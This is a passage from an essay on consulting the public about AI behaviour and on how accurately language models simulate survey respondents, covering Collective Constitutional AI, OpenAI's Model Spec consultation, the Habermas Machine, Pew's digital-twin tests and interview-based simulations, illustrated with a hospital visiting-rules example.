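The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults whose age, gender, income and location roughly matched the population, but screened out people who had never come across generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers wrote 21 initial statements, and each participant had to cast 30 votes before adding one. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and statements that were offensive, unclear or irrelevant, which left 275.

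To choose among these, they sorted participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted, then gave each statement s a score called group-aware consensus:

GAC(s) = P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2)

The cut-off was about 0.72, so a statement needed wide support in both groups. If everyone in the first group but only half of the second accepted a statement, it would score 0.5. In the hospital, A would fail if the quiet patients formed a group of their own. B's score would depend on how many of the 60% clicked "agree" for their second choice.

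The researchers set the cut-off by counting 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and taking the same number from the public. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution placed more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible to people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well in language and mathematics. When asked if the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

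On OpinionQA, a survey test built by Santurkar and colleagues, the model trained with public input matched the opinions of every US political group slightly less closely than the other model did. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give political opinions more often, which fits the public's request for impartiality. So people may not want a model that shares their opinions. A developer who measured only the match with survey answers would have concluded that public input had made the model less representative.

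Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely models trained this way follow a particular principle in their constitution.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. That is only partly right, because the score gives each opinion group something close to a veto. But a minority has this protection only if the software identifies it as a separate group. If a tenth of each of two groups rejects a statement on a question that matters to them, and everyone else accepts it, the statement scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is still above the cut-off.

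### Interviews about values

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) argues that the statements people agree on in Polis are often too vague to guide a model, such as "The AI should always do the right thing". It proposes asking people what they would pay attention to in a particular situation.

Klingefjord and colleagues asked a representative sample of 500 Americans about three divisive requests for advice, including one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A chatbot interviewed each participant and wrote a "values card" describing what that person thought mattered in the situation. According to one card, the model should help the girl find people with more life experience who can give her perspective. According to another, it should encourage her to choose for herself without imposing any agenda. Participants then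 saw pairs of cards and said which value was wiser for that situation. The answers form what the researchers call a moral graph, in which each link runs from one value to another that people judged wiser.

About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value hadn't come out as the wisest. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked at the top, although nobody had labelled these women experts. At the hospital, the manager might find that many visitors defer to a value from a patient who had spent a month on the ward.

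This comes closer to Habermas than a poll does, since people can recognise that somebody else understands something better. But they only judge one another's cards and can't ask a card's author questions. Klingefjord and colleagues also left training a model on such a graph to later work.

### OpenAI's collective alignment project

OpenAI has also consulted the public about its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) mentioned pilot studies in February with about 1,000 people. In August, its *Collective alignment* (2025) described a study of similar size. The participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States, and all could read English. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 requests and explained the rankings.

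The participants did not read the Model Spec. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to its interpretation of the Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. The rankings differed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. Researchers and models then proposed changes that might resolve these differences, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

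This is more a consultation than a deliberation. The participants didn't hear from one another, and OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't check the final proposals with them. It also says that they gave preferences on particular requests and may not have considered wider risks that its reviewers took into account, such as large-scale political persuasion. That is a fair reason not to adopt every preference automatically, but it could also be a reason to tell participants about those risks and ask them again.

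### Who takes part

Even a carefully chosen sample leaves people out. Huang and colleagues couldn't balance theirs by race because the survey company didn't track it, and OpenAI's excluded anyone who couldn't read English. People may also stay away because of the technology. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* reports a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of work combining crypto and AI, briefly discusses earlier experiments that OpenAI funded. It lists biased participant selection and frequent shifts in public opinion among their problems.

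Organisers can reduce the bias by drawing participants by lot and adjusting for who accepts, as the virtual assembly did. Developers can apply the same idea to existing data. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) trained models on feedback from panels that resembled US adults. An automated judge, using the constitution from Huang and colleagues' study, ranked these models above one trained on feedback from all available raters. This approach helps when the pool includes the people concerned, but weighting cannot add the views of people who never took part.

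Participants' views may still count for less if the system predicts their preferences inaccurately. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that a reward model may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, which would distort the simulated election. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions. They would also extend the method to 1,000 people by forming 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in stages that anyone can inspect.

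*Habermolt* (2026) points out that people's time would still be a limit, because they have to read, write and come back, and it proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. Busy people could then take part in some form, but the patient would again depend on a model's idea of what she would say.

### Agreement by vagueness

People can agree on a sentence because it doesn't commit them to anything. The scoring guide in *Agora* (2026) gives the example "the wage should be fair", which may win wide support but deserves a low score for quality. Tessler and colleagues (2026) concede that simply optimising for endorsement in very large groups might produce short, bland statements.

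An example that Bakker and colleagues picked at random shows a milder version of the problem. Two participants were mostly content with speed limits, though one wanted some urban limits lowered. The third wanted lower limits to cut pollution and deaths. The model wrote that the current limits were appropriate and that there should be stricter enforcement and more education about fuel efficiency and pollution. Its statement mentioned the third participant's reasons but left out her request for lower limits.

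A critique round gives participants a chance to object. Organisers can also ask people separately whether they agree with a statement and whether it settles the question. Fish and colleagues address vagueness in their guarantee by requiring that each person have one statement that captures their whole view. They argue that if people could count as represented by agreeing a little with several statements, the method would favour inoffensive ones.

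According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the critic Volpe thinks that aiming for consensus at all misunderstands Habermas. On this reading, people who argue have to suppose that agreement is possible, but nobody should steer them towards it. In their 2024 paper, Tessler and colleagues had already considered whether agreement is a desirable aim. They pointed out that a group statement can reflect a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as the result of a fair discussion even if they don't fully share its view. That works only if the system rewards such statements, which a reward model trained on how much people agree may not do.

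### Who writes the final text

Researchers make many decisions about the public's input before it affects a model. Huang and colleagues chose the opening statements, the software for grouping voters, the cut-off and the final wording. They also removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because they judged that the model couldn't do it. They took care to limit their influence, for example by having several people merge statements independently, and they published their data. But their participants couldn't vote on the finished constitution, and OpenAI's participants couldn't vote on the changes to its Spec.

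Some of this control is unavoidable. A developer has to refuse a popular rule that would help people build weapons, and somebody has to turn a thousand comments into a usable document. But the developer could easily show participants the final text, ask whether it matches what they meant, and publish the reasons for rejecting each proposal. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that the public keep revising a constitution, which would at least give people a chance to undo a mistake.

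Research by Zhu and colleagues, cited in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), found that language models' summaries systematically under-represent minority views and depend on the order of the contributions. The Habermas Machine's revised statements instead gave minority views too much weight, but they came from groups of about five whose members could object. That result may not apply to summaries of thousands of comments that nobody checks.

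### A vote and a discussion at the hospital

A vote between A and B gives A 60 to 40, and the manager can count it in an hour. Suppose he also recruits five people, three who want A and two who want B, and runs a round like the Habermas Machine's. The first statement says that relatives may stay in any room if they are considerate. One patient objects that she can't ask a stranger's husband to leave at two in the morning. A daughter explains that she only needs to be there on the nights when her father wakes up confused. The revised statement might read:

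> Nobody should be alone at night when they are dying, confused or very frightened, and patients in shared rooms need to sleep. Relatives may stay overnight in single rooms, and staff should offer those rooms first to patients who need someone with them. If none is free, one relative may stay in a shared room for that night, and staff should offer the other patients a move. We still disagree about visitors who come only for company. Three of us would allow them in shared rooms and two would not.

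This rule wasn't on the ballot, so no method of counting votes could have selected it. It also keeps the remaining disagreement visible. The members write privately, so the patient doesn't have to argue with the husband in the next bed, but she also loses the chance to get to know him. *Computation and Deliberation*, a post on the Communications of the ACM blog, argues that AI should strengthen this human side of deliberation.

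The discussion has drawbacks that the vote doesn't. Five people can't represent everyone the rule affects, and the machine doesn't check whether their beliefs are true. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the Habermas Machine relies on participants who are already informed, so the manager would have to tell them how many single rooms there are and how noisy the shared ones get. He could then let everyone vote on A, B and the revised rule. If most people still choose A, they will at least have read how it would affect the patient in the next bed.

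## How accurately models portray groups and individuals

Consulting people takes time, and even a good consultation reaches only some of those concerned. If a model could work out what every patient, relative and nurse would say about night visitors, the manager could consider all their views in an afternoon. Harsanyi's chooser needs this ability because he has to know how each policy would feel to each person, but Young denied that anyone can gain it by imagination alone. Researchers have tested whether people and language models can reconstruct a viewpoint without the person who holds it.

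### Imagining and asking

*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether taking someone's perspective helps people understand that person better. Participants judged emotions from faces and postures, tried to tell fake smiles from real ones, or predicted what their partners liked to do. Some were told to take the other person's perspective. The researchers had first described one of eight such tests to each of 336 online workers, and about two-thirds predicted that perspective-taking would help. In the experiments, it didn't consistently make participants more accurate, and overall it seemed to make them slightly less so.

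Earlier studies looked more encouraging, partly because of the questions researchers chose. People tend to assume that others share their opinions, and perspective-taking weakens that assumption. If a study asks Republicans and Democrats only about issues that divide them, people who more often guess the opposite of their own view will score better without having learned anything. Where people agree, guessing this way makes them less accurate. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment in which married couples would have predicted each other's preferences better by giving their own.

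The last of the 25 experiments compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking about it, in 104 couples who had been together for an average of ten years. One partner predicted how the other would rate 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Before predicting, some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others asked their partner about all or half of the statements for five minutes, and a control group used whatever strategy they liked.

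| Strategy | Exact predictions out of 20 | Average miss, in scale points |
|---|---|---|
| Own choice of strategy | 4.90 | 1.46 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 3.95 | 1.71 |
| Asking about half the statements (two groups) | 6.35 and 7.43 | 1.21 and 1.15 |
| Asking about all the statements | 8.60 | 0.88 |

People unsurprisingly did better after hearing the answers, although they still had to turn a conversation into numbers. Asking about half of the statements did not help with the other half, which Eyal and colleagues attribute to having chosen unrelated statements. Participants also overestimated their accuracy, thinking on average that they had got 13.7 statements exactly right when they had got 6.2. Those who had asked were about as confident as those who had imagined.

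This supports Young's warning about projection. A manager who spends five minutes imagining a patient's night learns nothing new about her. A language model might know more than he does, because it has learned from what many patients have written about trying to sleep in hospital. How well a model portrays a patient should therefore depend on what it knows about her and about people like her. Models can also do better than people at some kinds of prediction. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 did better than people at rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication, though these opponents were computer programs.

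### The average, the spread and the person

Researchers score these portraits in several ways, and a model can do well on one score and badly on another. Suppose five patients rate how much they need quiet at night, from 1 to 7, and answer 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Here are three possible sets of predictions, in the same order.

| Predictions | Group average | Spread | Average miss per patient | Ranking of patients |
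|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | Exact | None | 1.2 | None |
| Reversed: 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 | Exact | Exact | 2.4 | Backwards |
| Shifted: 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1 too high | Exact | 1.0 | Exact |

The flat predictions would be enough if the manager only wanted to know how much patients need quiet on average. To find out how many patients are desperate for it, he would also need predictions that vary as much as the patients' actual needs. To decide whom to move to a single room, he would need to know which patients need quiet most, and the reversed predictions would lead him to move the patient who minds noise least.

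Many studies of survey answers, including those that use OpinionQA, compare the distribution of answers to each question without matching simulated people to real ones. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) distinguishes these from studies that check each person's answers, and notes that scoring one question at a time can miss whether simulated people hold the same combinations of opinions as real people.

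Accuracy about individuals can conflict with a realistic spread of answers. Suppose a model has the same information about each of 100 people, of whom 60 want A and 40 want B. If it predicts A for everyone, it gets 60% right but never predicts B. If it assigns A and B at random in the right proportions, it keeps the spread but gets only 52% right on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Any method that makes its best guess about each person will therefore tend to produce too little variety. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, 2026) found this lack of variety in conventional statistical models as well as language models.

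A score for individuals also needs a ceiling, because people don't always give the same answer twice. They may misread a question or have no settled opinion, and sometimes they change their minds. Researchers ask the same people again, often two weeks later, and compare the model's accuracy with how closely people match their own earlier answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes research that treats this self-consistency as the natural reference point for simulations of individuals.

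How consistently people repeat their own answers sets a practical limit on how well a model can predict them, though a model can mathematically exceed it. A patient who says yes on 80% of days would give the same answer on two random days 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while a model that always predicted yes would be right 80% of the time. Still, a model that matches people's answers about as often as they repeat them has captured most of what anyone could expect to predict.

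### The first simulated samples

Lisa Argyle and colleagues made the best-known early case for simulated respondents in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They gave GPT-3 short descriptions of real participants in American election surveys, including their race, age and politics, and had it predict each person's vote. The predictions correlated with the participants' votes at about 0.9 in three presidential elections. But the descriptions included party and ideology, and an American's party alone predicts their vote fairly well. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) credits Argyle and colleagues with a stronger finding, that in the best cases such samples reproduce both the averages and some of the relationships among people's characteristics and opinions.

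In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), James Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT play survey respondents and rate how warmly they felt towards various social and political groups. The average ratings were often close to real ones, but a researcher who checked only the averages could have missed other problems. The ratings varied too little from one simulated person to the next, and the results changed when the prompt was altered slightly or when the same prompt was repeated a few months later.

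Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson (2025) studied how models answer when a prompt gives them an identity, such as a race, gender or disability. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, they compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 identities. Some people answered as members of a group, and outsiders answered as they imagined its members would. For many groups, the models' answers resembled the outsiders' imitations more than the members' own answers. The models' answers also varied less than the members' did.

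Wang and colleagues trace two faults to training: models portray groups as outsiders see them, and they understate the differences among members. People seldom state their identity when they write online about, say, immigration or cooking, so much of the text that mentions a group comes from outsiders. A hospital that prompts a model to speak "as an elderly patient" may well get a younger person's idea of old age. Training also rewards a model for likely answers, which favours the typical member over the unusual one. Prompting with a name common in a group instead of the group's label reduced the first fault but didn't eliminate it.

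### Surveys in 2026

Newer models still make these mistakes. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) compares three surveys of American adults with the answers of "digital twins", simulated respondents each modeled on one real person. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 each person's demographic details and voting history, 71 of their answers to an earlier survey, and observations about them that GPT-5.1 had written in the role of an expert. The comparison covered between 3,398 and 6,700 people per survey.

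Across nearly 300 questions, the twins' results differed from real people's by an average of 12 percentage points. The twins often turned a common opinion in a group into a nearly universal one. Among Hispanic twins, 97% were at least somewhat likely to follow the football World Cup, compared with 43% of real Hispanic adults, and 95% of Republican twins had a favourable view of Israel, compared with 58% of real Republicans. The twins also overstated people's knowledge, with 98% able to identify a right that the First Amendment protects, compared with 52% of real people.

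In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 20% of people reported trouble falling asleep every day or most days, compared with 1% of the AI twins. A hospital manager who relied on the twins' answers might conclude that hardly anyone needs a quiet ward. On 47% of questions, at least one possible answer got no responses from the twins, which never happened in the surveys of people.

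Opinions can also change after a model's training ends. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) reports that real approval of President Trump's performance fell from 37% in January to 34% in April, while the twins put it at 46% both times.

Pew Research Center notes that asking a model directly for a population's overall result is generally more accurate than using twins, so models can probably do better on averages than Pew's 12 points suggest. Pew chose twins to see where the errors arise. The errors also depend on the model. In a smaller comparison, GPT-5.1 made the public look more extreme than it is, while Claude made it look more moderate.

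Another system did much better on presidential approval. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found that it came within 2.1 points of a real poll on that question and within 1.8 points on which party people would support for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it missed by up to 12.8 points. Their report comes from Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in the result. The pattern still makes sense, because a model can learn a frequently polled figure from old polls but has no published poll of this ward to learn from.

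Results for groups are better when researchers train a system for the task. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested such a system on survey questions left out of its training. The system's answers had an average total variation distance of 0.045 from the real ones, compared with 0.051 for a statistical model and 0.056 for using the national figure for every group. In a separate comparison, the system got the direction of differences between groups right 84% of the time, against 77% for the statistical model. These gains are modest, and the test questions came from families of surveys that were represented in the system's training data.

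Current general-purpose models seem to fall somewhere in between. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* found that GPT-5.4 gave moderately faithful estimates of population averages but still produced too little variation. Ku gave models a Taiwanese voter's answers to some questions from a 2024 election study and had them predict her answers to others. They were right 52% of the time, within six percentage points of a statistical model trained on the same population. Accuracy ranged from 67% on attitudes toward parties to 23% on sovereignty, a central issue in Taiwanese politics.

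### Two hours of listening

The best evidence that models can portray individuals comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI voice interviewer spent about two hours asking each participant about their life story and views on society, using an existing set of questions and adding follow-ups. Participants then completed the General Social Survey, a personality questionnaire, five economic games for real money and five experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

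The researchers first simulated these people with GPT-4o and later repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5. For each participant, they gave the model different information and asked it to answer as that person. They withheld the answers it had to predict and removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview. These are the results for the remaining 150 core questions.

| Basis for the prediction | Exact answers |
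|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Claude with demographics | 60.4% |
| Claude with a paragraph the person wrote about herself | 59.7% |
| Claude with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude with her other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Claude with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person herself, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Knowing someone's age, race, gender and politics made Claude barely more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. With the interview and survey answers, it closed about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and how consistently people repeated their own answers when retested. The study's first version became known for its 85% figure, which is the model's accuracy divided by the participants' retest accuracy. On that scale, the new figure would be about 92%, but always guessing the most common answer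 would score about 75%.

The simulations that used the interview and survey also reduced the flattening that Wang and Bisbee and their colleagues had described. The spread of their answers was 87% of the real spread, compared with 70% for simulations based only on demographics. The demographic simulations agreed more often with simulations given no information about the person (75%) than with the person's own answers (61%). With the interview and survey, those figures were 64% and 73%, so the model had begun to describe the individual and not just people in general.

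The improvement didn't extend to the economic games, which involved sharing money and trusting strangers. In those games, no version of the simulation came closer to people's choices than predicting the average choice for everyone. Simulated experiments also exaggerated the effects of treatments, by a median factor of 8.2 with demographics and 4.9 with interviews and survey answers. A scientist who used such a simulation to plan an experiment would recruit too few people.

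Park and colleagues preregistered their main measures, meaning they publicly recorded them beforehand, but they did not preregister the combination of interviews and survey answers that did best. Four of the researchers have stakes in Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, and another cofounded a similar company. The study was designed and its data collected before either company existed, and the results include several failures, so I see no strong reason to distrust them, but an independent team should repeat the study.

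### Twins facing new questions

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, reached a much less favourable result using a lot of information about each person. They used Twin-2K-500, a collection of 2,058 people's answers to 500 questions each (*Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, 2026). The questions covered demographics, personality, reasoning, economic preferences and well-known experiments on bias.

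The researchers then invited the same people to 19 new preregistered studies on subjects such as hiring by algorithm, privacy and the sharing of misinformation, and 1,784 took part. GPT-4.1 received each person's full record and answered the same questions, which gave 164 outcomes to compare. Accuracy is 1 minus the ratio of the average error to the scale's range, so an average error of one point on a seven-point scale, which has a range of six, gives 0.833.

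| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The model's accuracy with the full record was close enough to its accuracy with demographics that the difference could be due to chance. The correlation did improve, so the record helped the model rank people by their answers. On one question about feeling a lack of control, the correlation rose from 0.11 to 0.56, while accuracy only rose from 0.89 to 0.91. In the hospital example, the model got better at ranking the patients but not much closer to their actual ratings.

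An average correlation of 0.2 is still weak. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. They calculated it across people for each question, whereas the first version of the interview study calculated it across questions for each person, which makes a high correlation much easier to achieve. For example, most patients rate kind nurses above hospital food, so a model could predict which of the two a patient will rate higher without knowing anything about her.

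The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their answers were also closer to those of a model given no personal information than to those of the people they were supposed to represent. The twins were more accurate for people with more education or income and for political moderates. Their typical error in estimating group averages was about what one would expect from surveying ten real people.

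Better models did not solve the problem in this study. The researchers tried several others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest average correlation from any configuration was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with a different setting. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly warns that a low average error is not by itself evidence that a model can predict individuals. In its tests of inferring personality from people's writing, many models' estimates stayed close to typical scores, and even GPT-4, the best of the exceptions, succeeded only in some respects.

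### What made the better portraits possible

Peng and colleagues and Park and colleagues used different models and measures, so their results aren't directly comparable. But the most likely reason for the difference is how closely the information given to the model matched the questions it had to answer. The interviews and the General Social Survey both cover family, work, religion and politics. Claude also had participants' answers to other questions from the same survey. In the digital-twin studies, the model had to predict an opinion about a hiring algorithm from a personality test.

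Park and colleagues examined this for 200 participants. Even excluding obvious overlaps, the interviews contained explicit answers to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring answers to about four in ten. For example, a participant who says she is a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Similarly, the couples predicted better only on the statements they had discussed. The economic games fit the pattern too, since people had described their lives and values but not what they would do with ten dollars in a game with a stranger.

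The amount of information seems to matter less. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. When they replaced the transcripts with bullet points, accuracy was 68.7%, so the way people spoke added little beyond the facts they gave. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* suggests that accuracy may depend on how someone's answers are organised as well as on how many the model is given.

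Other people's answers also improve predictions. A conventional statistical method reached 72.6% accuracy by using participants' demographics and other survey answers, and learning from how other participants had answered each target question. This nearly matched Claude's best result without anything one would call perspective-taking, but Claude didn't need anyone else's answers to the question. Researchers then combined both sources by training a smaller open model on interviews, survey answers and other participants' target answers, which raised accuracy to 75.2%. The same training with only demographics reached 62.2%.

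This evidence is a problem for anyone who hopes to represent people without involving them. The most accurate portraits of individuals relied on what they had said about themselves, and each participant was paid $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. That cost might be worthwhile for a hospital, which could reuse one interview for many later decisions. But the hospital would still have to interview the patient, and it couldn't assume that questions about her family would reveal her views on overnight visitors.

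### Centaur

Another approach is to train a model on a large record of human behaviour. Marcel Binz and colleagues built Centaur, presented in *Nature* in 2025, by fine-tuning a version of Llama on more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data more accurately than established psychological models did. It also remained accurate after some changes to the experiments' stories and structure.

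Critics doubted that this made Centaur a model of the human mind. Jeffrey Bowers and other psychologists pointed out that it could recall hundreds of digits in a memory test where people manage about seven. When Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks, Centaur often kept making the choices people had made under the original instructions. It may therefore have learned patterns in the records without understanding what participants had to do.

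Someone who only wants predictions could accept both criticisms. But predicting what people typically choose in an experiment is also different from portraying a particular person. Peng and colleagues tried Centaur as the basis for their digital twins, and it did worse than GPT. They caution that this could be due to the older Llama model underlying Centaur or to how they presented the questions. The result is weak evidence against Centaur's general approach, but training on many people's behaviour may not produce a good portrait of each of them.

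### The test that would settle it

A convincing test would have a model predict how specific people will answer questions that neither the model nor those people have seen before. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) argues for checking predictions against real answers from the people a simulation is meant to represent. Researchers should also register the predictions before anyone answers, so that they can't later choose the prompt or score that makes the model look most accurate.

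The predictions then need to be compared with a simple baseline. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) uses a "demographic lookup", which predicts a person's answer from the answers of people with the same detailed demographic profile. If there are too few of them, it uses a broader group and, if necessary, everyone's answers. A simulation that is no more accurate than this lookup adds nothing to what can be predicted from demographics alone.

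At the hospital, researchers might interview 300 patients about their lives, health and nights on the ward, then write questions the interviews hadn't covered, such as whether a patient would give up a single room for someone who is dying. The model would predict each patient's answers from the interview, and a second set of predictions would use only age, sex, ward and diagnosis. After registering both sets, the researchers would put the questions to the patients, then repeat them two weeks later. They would report how well the model predicted the group's average, the spread of answers, individual answers and the ranking of patients. They would compare each result with the second set of predictions and with how consistently the patients answered across the two rounds. They could also ask relatives, who often speak for patients now, to predict the patients' answers.

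Peng and colleagues have come closest to this, and their twins were no more accurate with the full record than with demographics alone. The interview study found a large gain over demographics, but it used a published survey whose topics overlapped with those of the interviews. If a current model with interviews made the same gain on new questions, that would be strong evidence that a model can infer a person's views on matters she hasn't discussed. If the gain disappeared, the hospital would have to ask her about each new matter.

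Even a good result might not apply to every patient on the ward. Participants in the interview study could all talk in English for two hours. A patient on a ventilator or with advanced dementia can't do that, so the researchers would need to test separately how well the model does with only a few written answers or a daughter's account.

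## Is a statistical portrait enough to represent a person?

Suppose the hospital runs that test and, from one interview with each patient, the model predicts her answer about overnight visitors as reliably as she would repeat it two weeks later. The manager could then set the rule without speaking to anyone. Some people would see nothing wrong with that, since he would have the same information either way. Others think he would still have left the patients out.

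### A mean, a distribution, a predicted individual and a person

The crudest statistical portrait of a hospital ward is a mean. Suppose ten patients rate how much overnight visitors would bother them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (they couldn't sleep). Five answer 1 and five answer 5. The mean is 3, though nobody answered 3, and it would be the same if everyone had. A manager who plans as if every patient had answered 3 might let visitors stay until midnight. Five patients would then be alone after midnight, and the other five would lie awake until then. Midnight may still be a reasonable compromise, but the manager would have to defend it as a compromise between two groups, and he can't tell from the mean that there are two.

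A distribution does show him, because it gives the share of patients who chose each answer. But separate distributions for separate questions don't show which answers go together. Imagine asking 100 patients whether they want a relative to stay overnight, and whether they would accept other patients' relatives staying. Fifty say yes to both and fifty say no to both. A model that matches each question separately gives 50% yes on each, which is exactly right. If it draws the two answers independently, these are the patients it simulates:

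| Wants own relative to stay | Accepts other people's relatives | Real patients | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 50 | 25 |
| No | No | 50 | 25 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 25 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 25 |

Half of the simulated patients combine answers in a way that no real patient did. A quarter of all the simulated patients want company for themselves but would deny it to their neighbours, and the manager might design a rule to deal with this selfishness, which nobody on the ward has shown. He can't detect the error from the two 50% figures, because they are compatible with any number of patients from 0 to 50 saying yes to both questions. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) explains that working out how the people who gave one answer responded to another question requires records that link each person's answers, or extra assumptions.

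Real simulations have this problem too. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko had six language models play people with given demographic attributes and answer 100 questions from each of two surveys of US residents. They measured how far each real respondent's full set of answers was from the most similar simulated set. They compared these distances with the distances between real respondents and their nearest real neighbours, concentrating on the people whom the simulation matched worst. A score of 1 means the simulated people come as close to the real ones as a fresh sample of real people would, and higher scores are worse.

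On the World Values Survey, the models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. Drawing each answer independently from the real shares, as in the table above, scored 1.16, and a statistical method that also used the correlations between pairs of questions scored 1.04. The comparison favors the statistical methods, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people the methods were meant to match. With larger models and more reasoning, some scores came close to that of the independent draws or fell below it, but none got as low as the method that used correlations. Some models produced mostly typical people, so respondents with unusual combinations of views had nobody like them in the simulation.

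A better model may not be able to fix this from a demographic profile alone. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) argues that the links between a person's answers come from differences between people that the profile doesn't record. Two seventy-year-old women on the same ward may disagree about visitors because one of them spent her last stay listening to a stranger's family. A simulation can reproduce the links only by inventing such differences, and language models tend to make the answers fit together more neatly than real people's do. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) therefore advises evaluators to count this as a failure. A simulated population could pass every such test and still consist entirely of invented patients with invented histories.

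Unlike a description of a group, a model's prediction can be about a particular person. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a woman will answer 5 to a manager's survey question. She can also explain her answer, or tell the manager that he has asked the wrong question. *'Simulacrum of Stories'* (2024) reports interviews with 19 researchers who questioned GPT-4 while it played the role of people from their own studies. They found the model much more agreeable than their participants, who contradicted them all the time. One researcher, for example, had assumed that ride-sharing apps tell drivers little about their work, until some drivers told her they got all the information they needed.

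That model was from early 2024, and developers could train a newer one to object more often. But even if the portrait included the woman's objections accurately, and the manager read in a printout that she would complain about the visitors' phones, it would still seem odd to say that she had complained.

### Resembling people and acting for them

Political theorists often begin with Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which distinguishes several meanings of representation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, Pitkin's descriptive representation means that representatives resemble the people they represent. A parliament represents a country in this sense if its members have the same mix of ages, jobs and backgrounds as the population. Substantive representation means "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive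 to them". Pitkin also discusses the formal arrangements of authorisation, the process that gives a representative her position, and accountability, which lets the people she represents punish her or make her answer to them.

A statistical portrait represents people by resembling them, and accuracy scores measure how closely it does so. Even a perfect score isn't evidence that anyone authorised the portrait or could hold someone to account for it. Pitkin criticised descriptive representation for leaving "no room for representation as accountability". For example, a woman's identical twin may share all of her opinions and still have no right to consent to an operation for her. Her brother may have that right because she appointed him, even if he disagrees with her about everything.

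The political theorist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes accountability as giving an account, in which representatives explain what they did and why, from accountability as the power to sanction them. A language model can produce an explanation on request, but *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that accountability also requires a human agent or institution that others can sanction, remove or overrule. The hospital could replace its model, but that would be a decision about equipment rather than a sanction.

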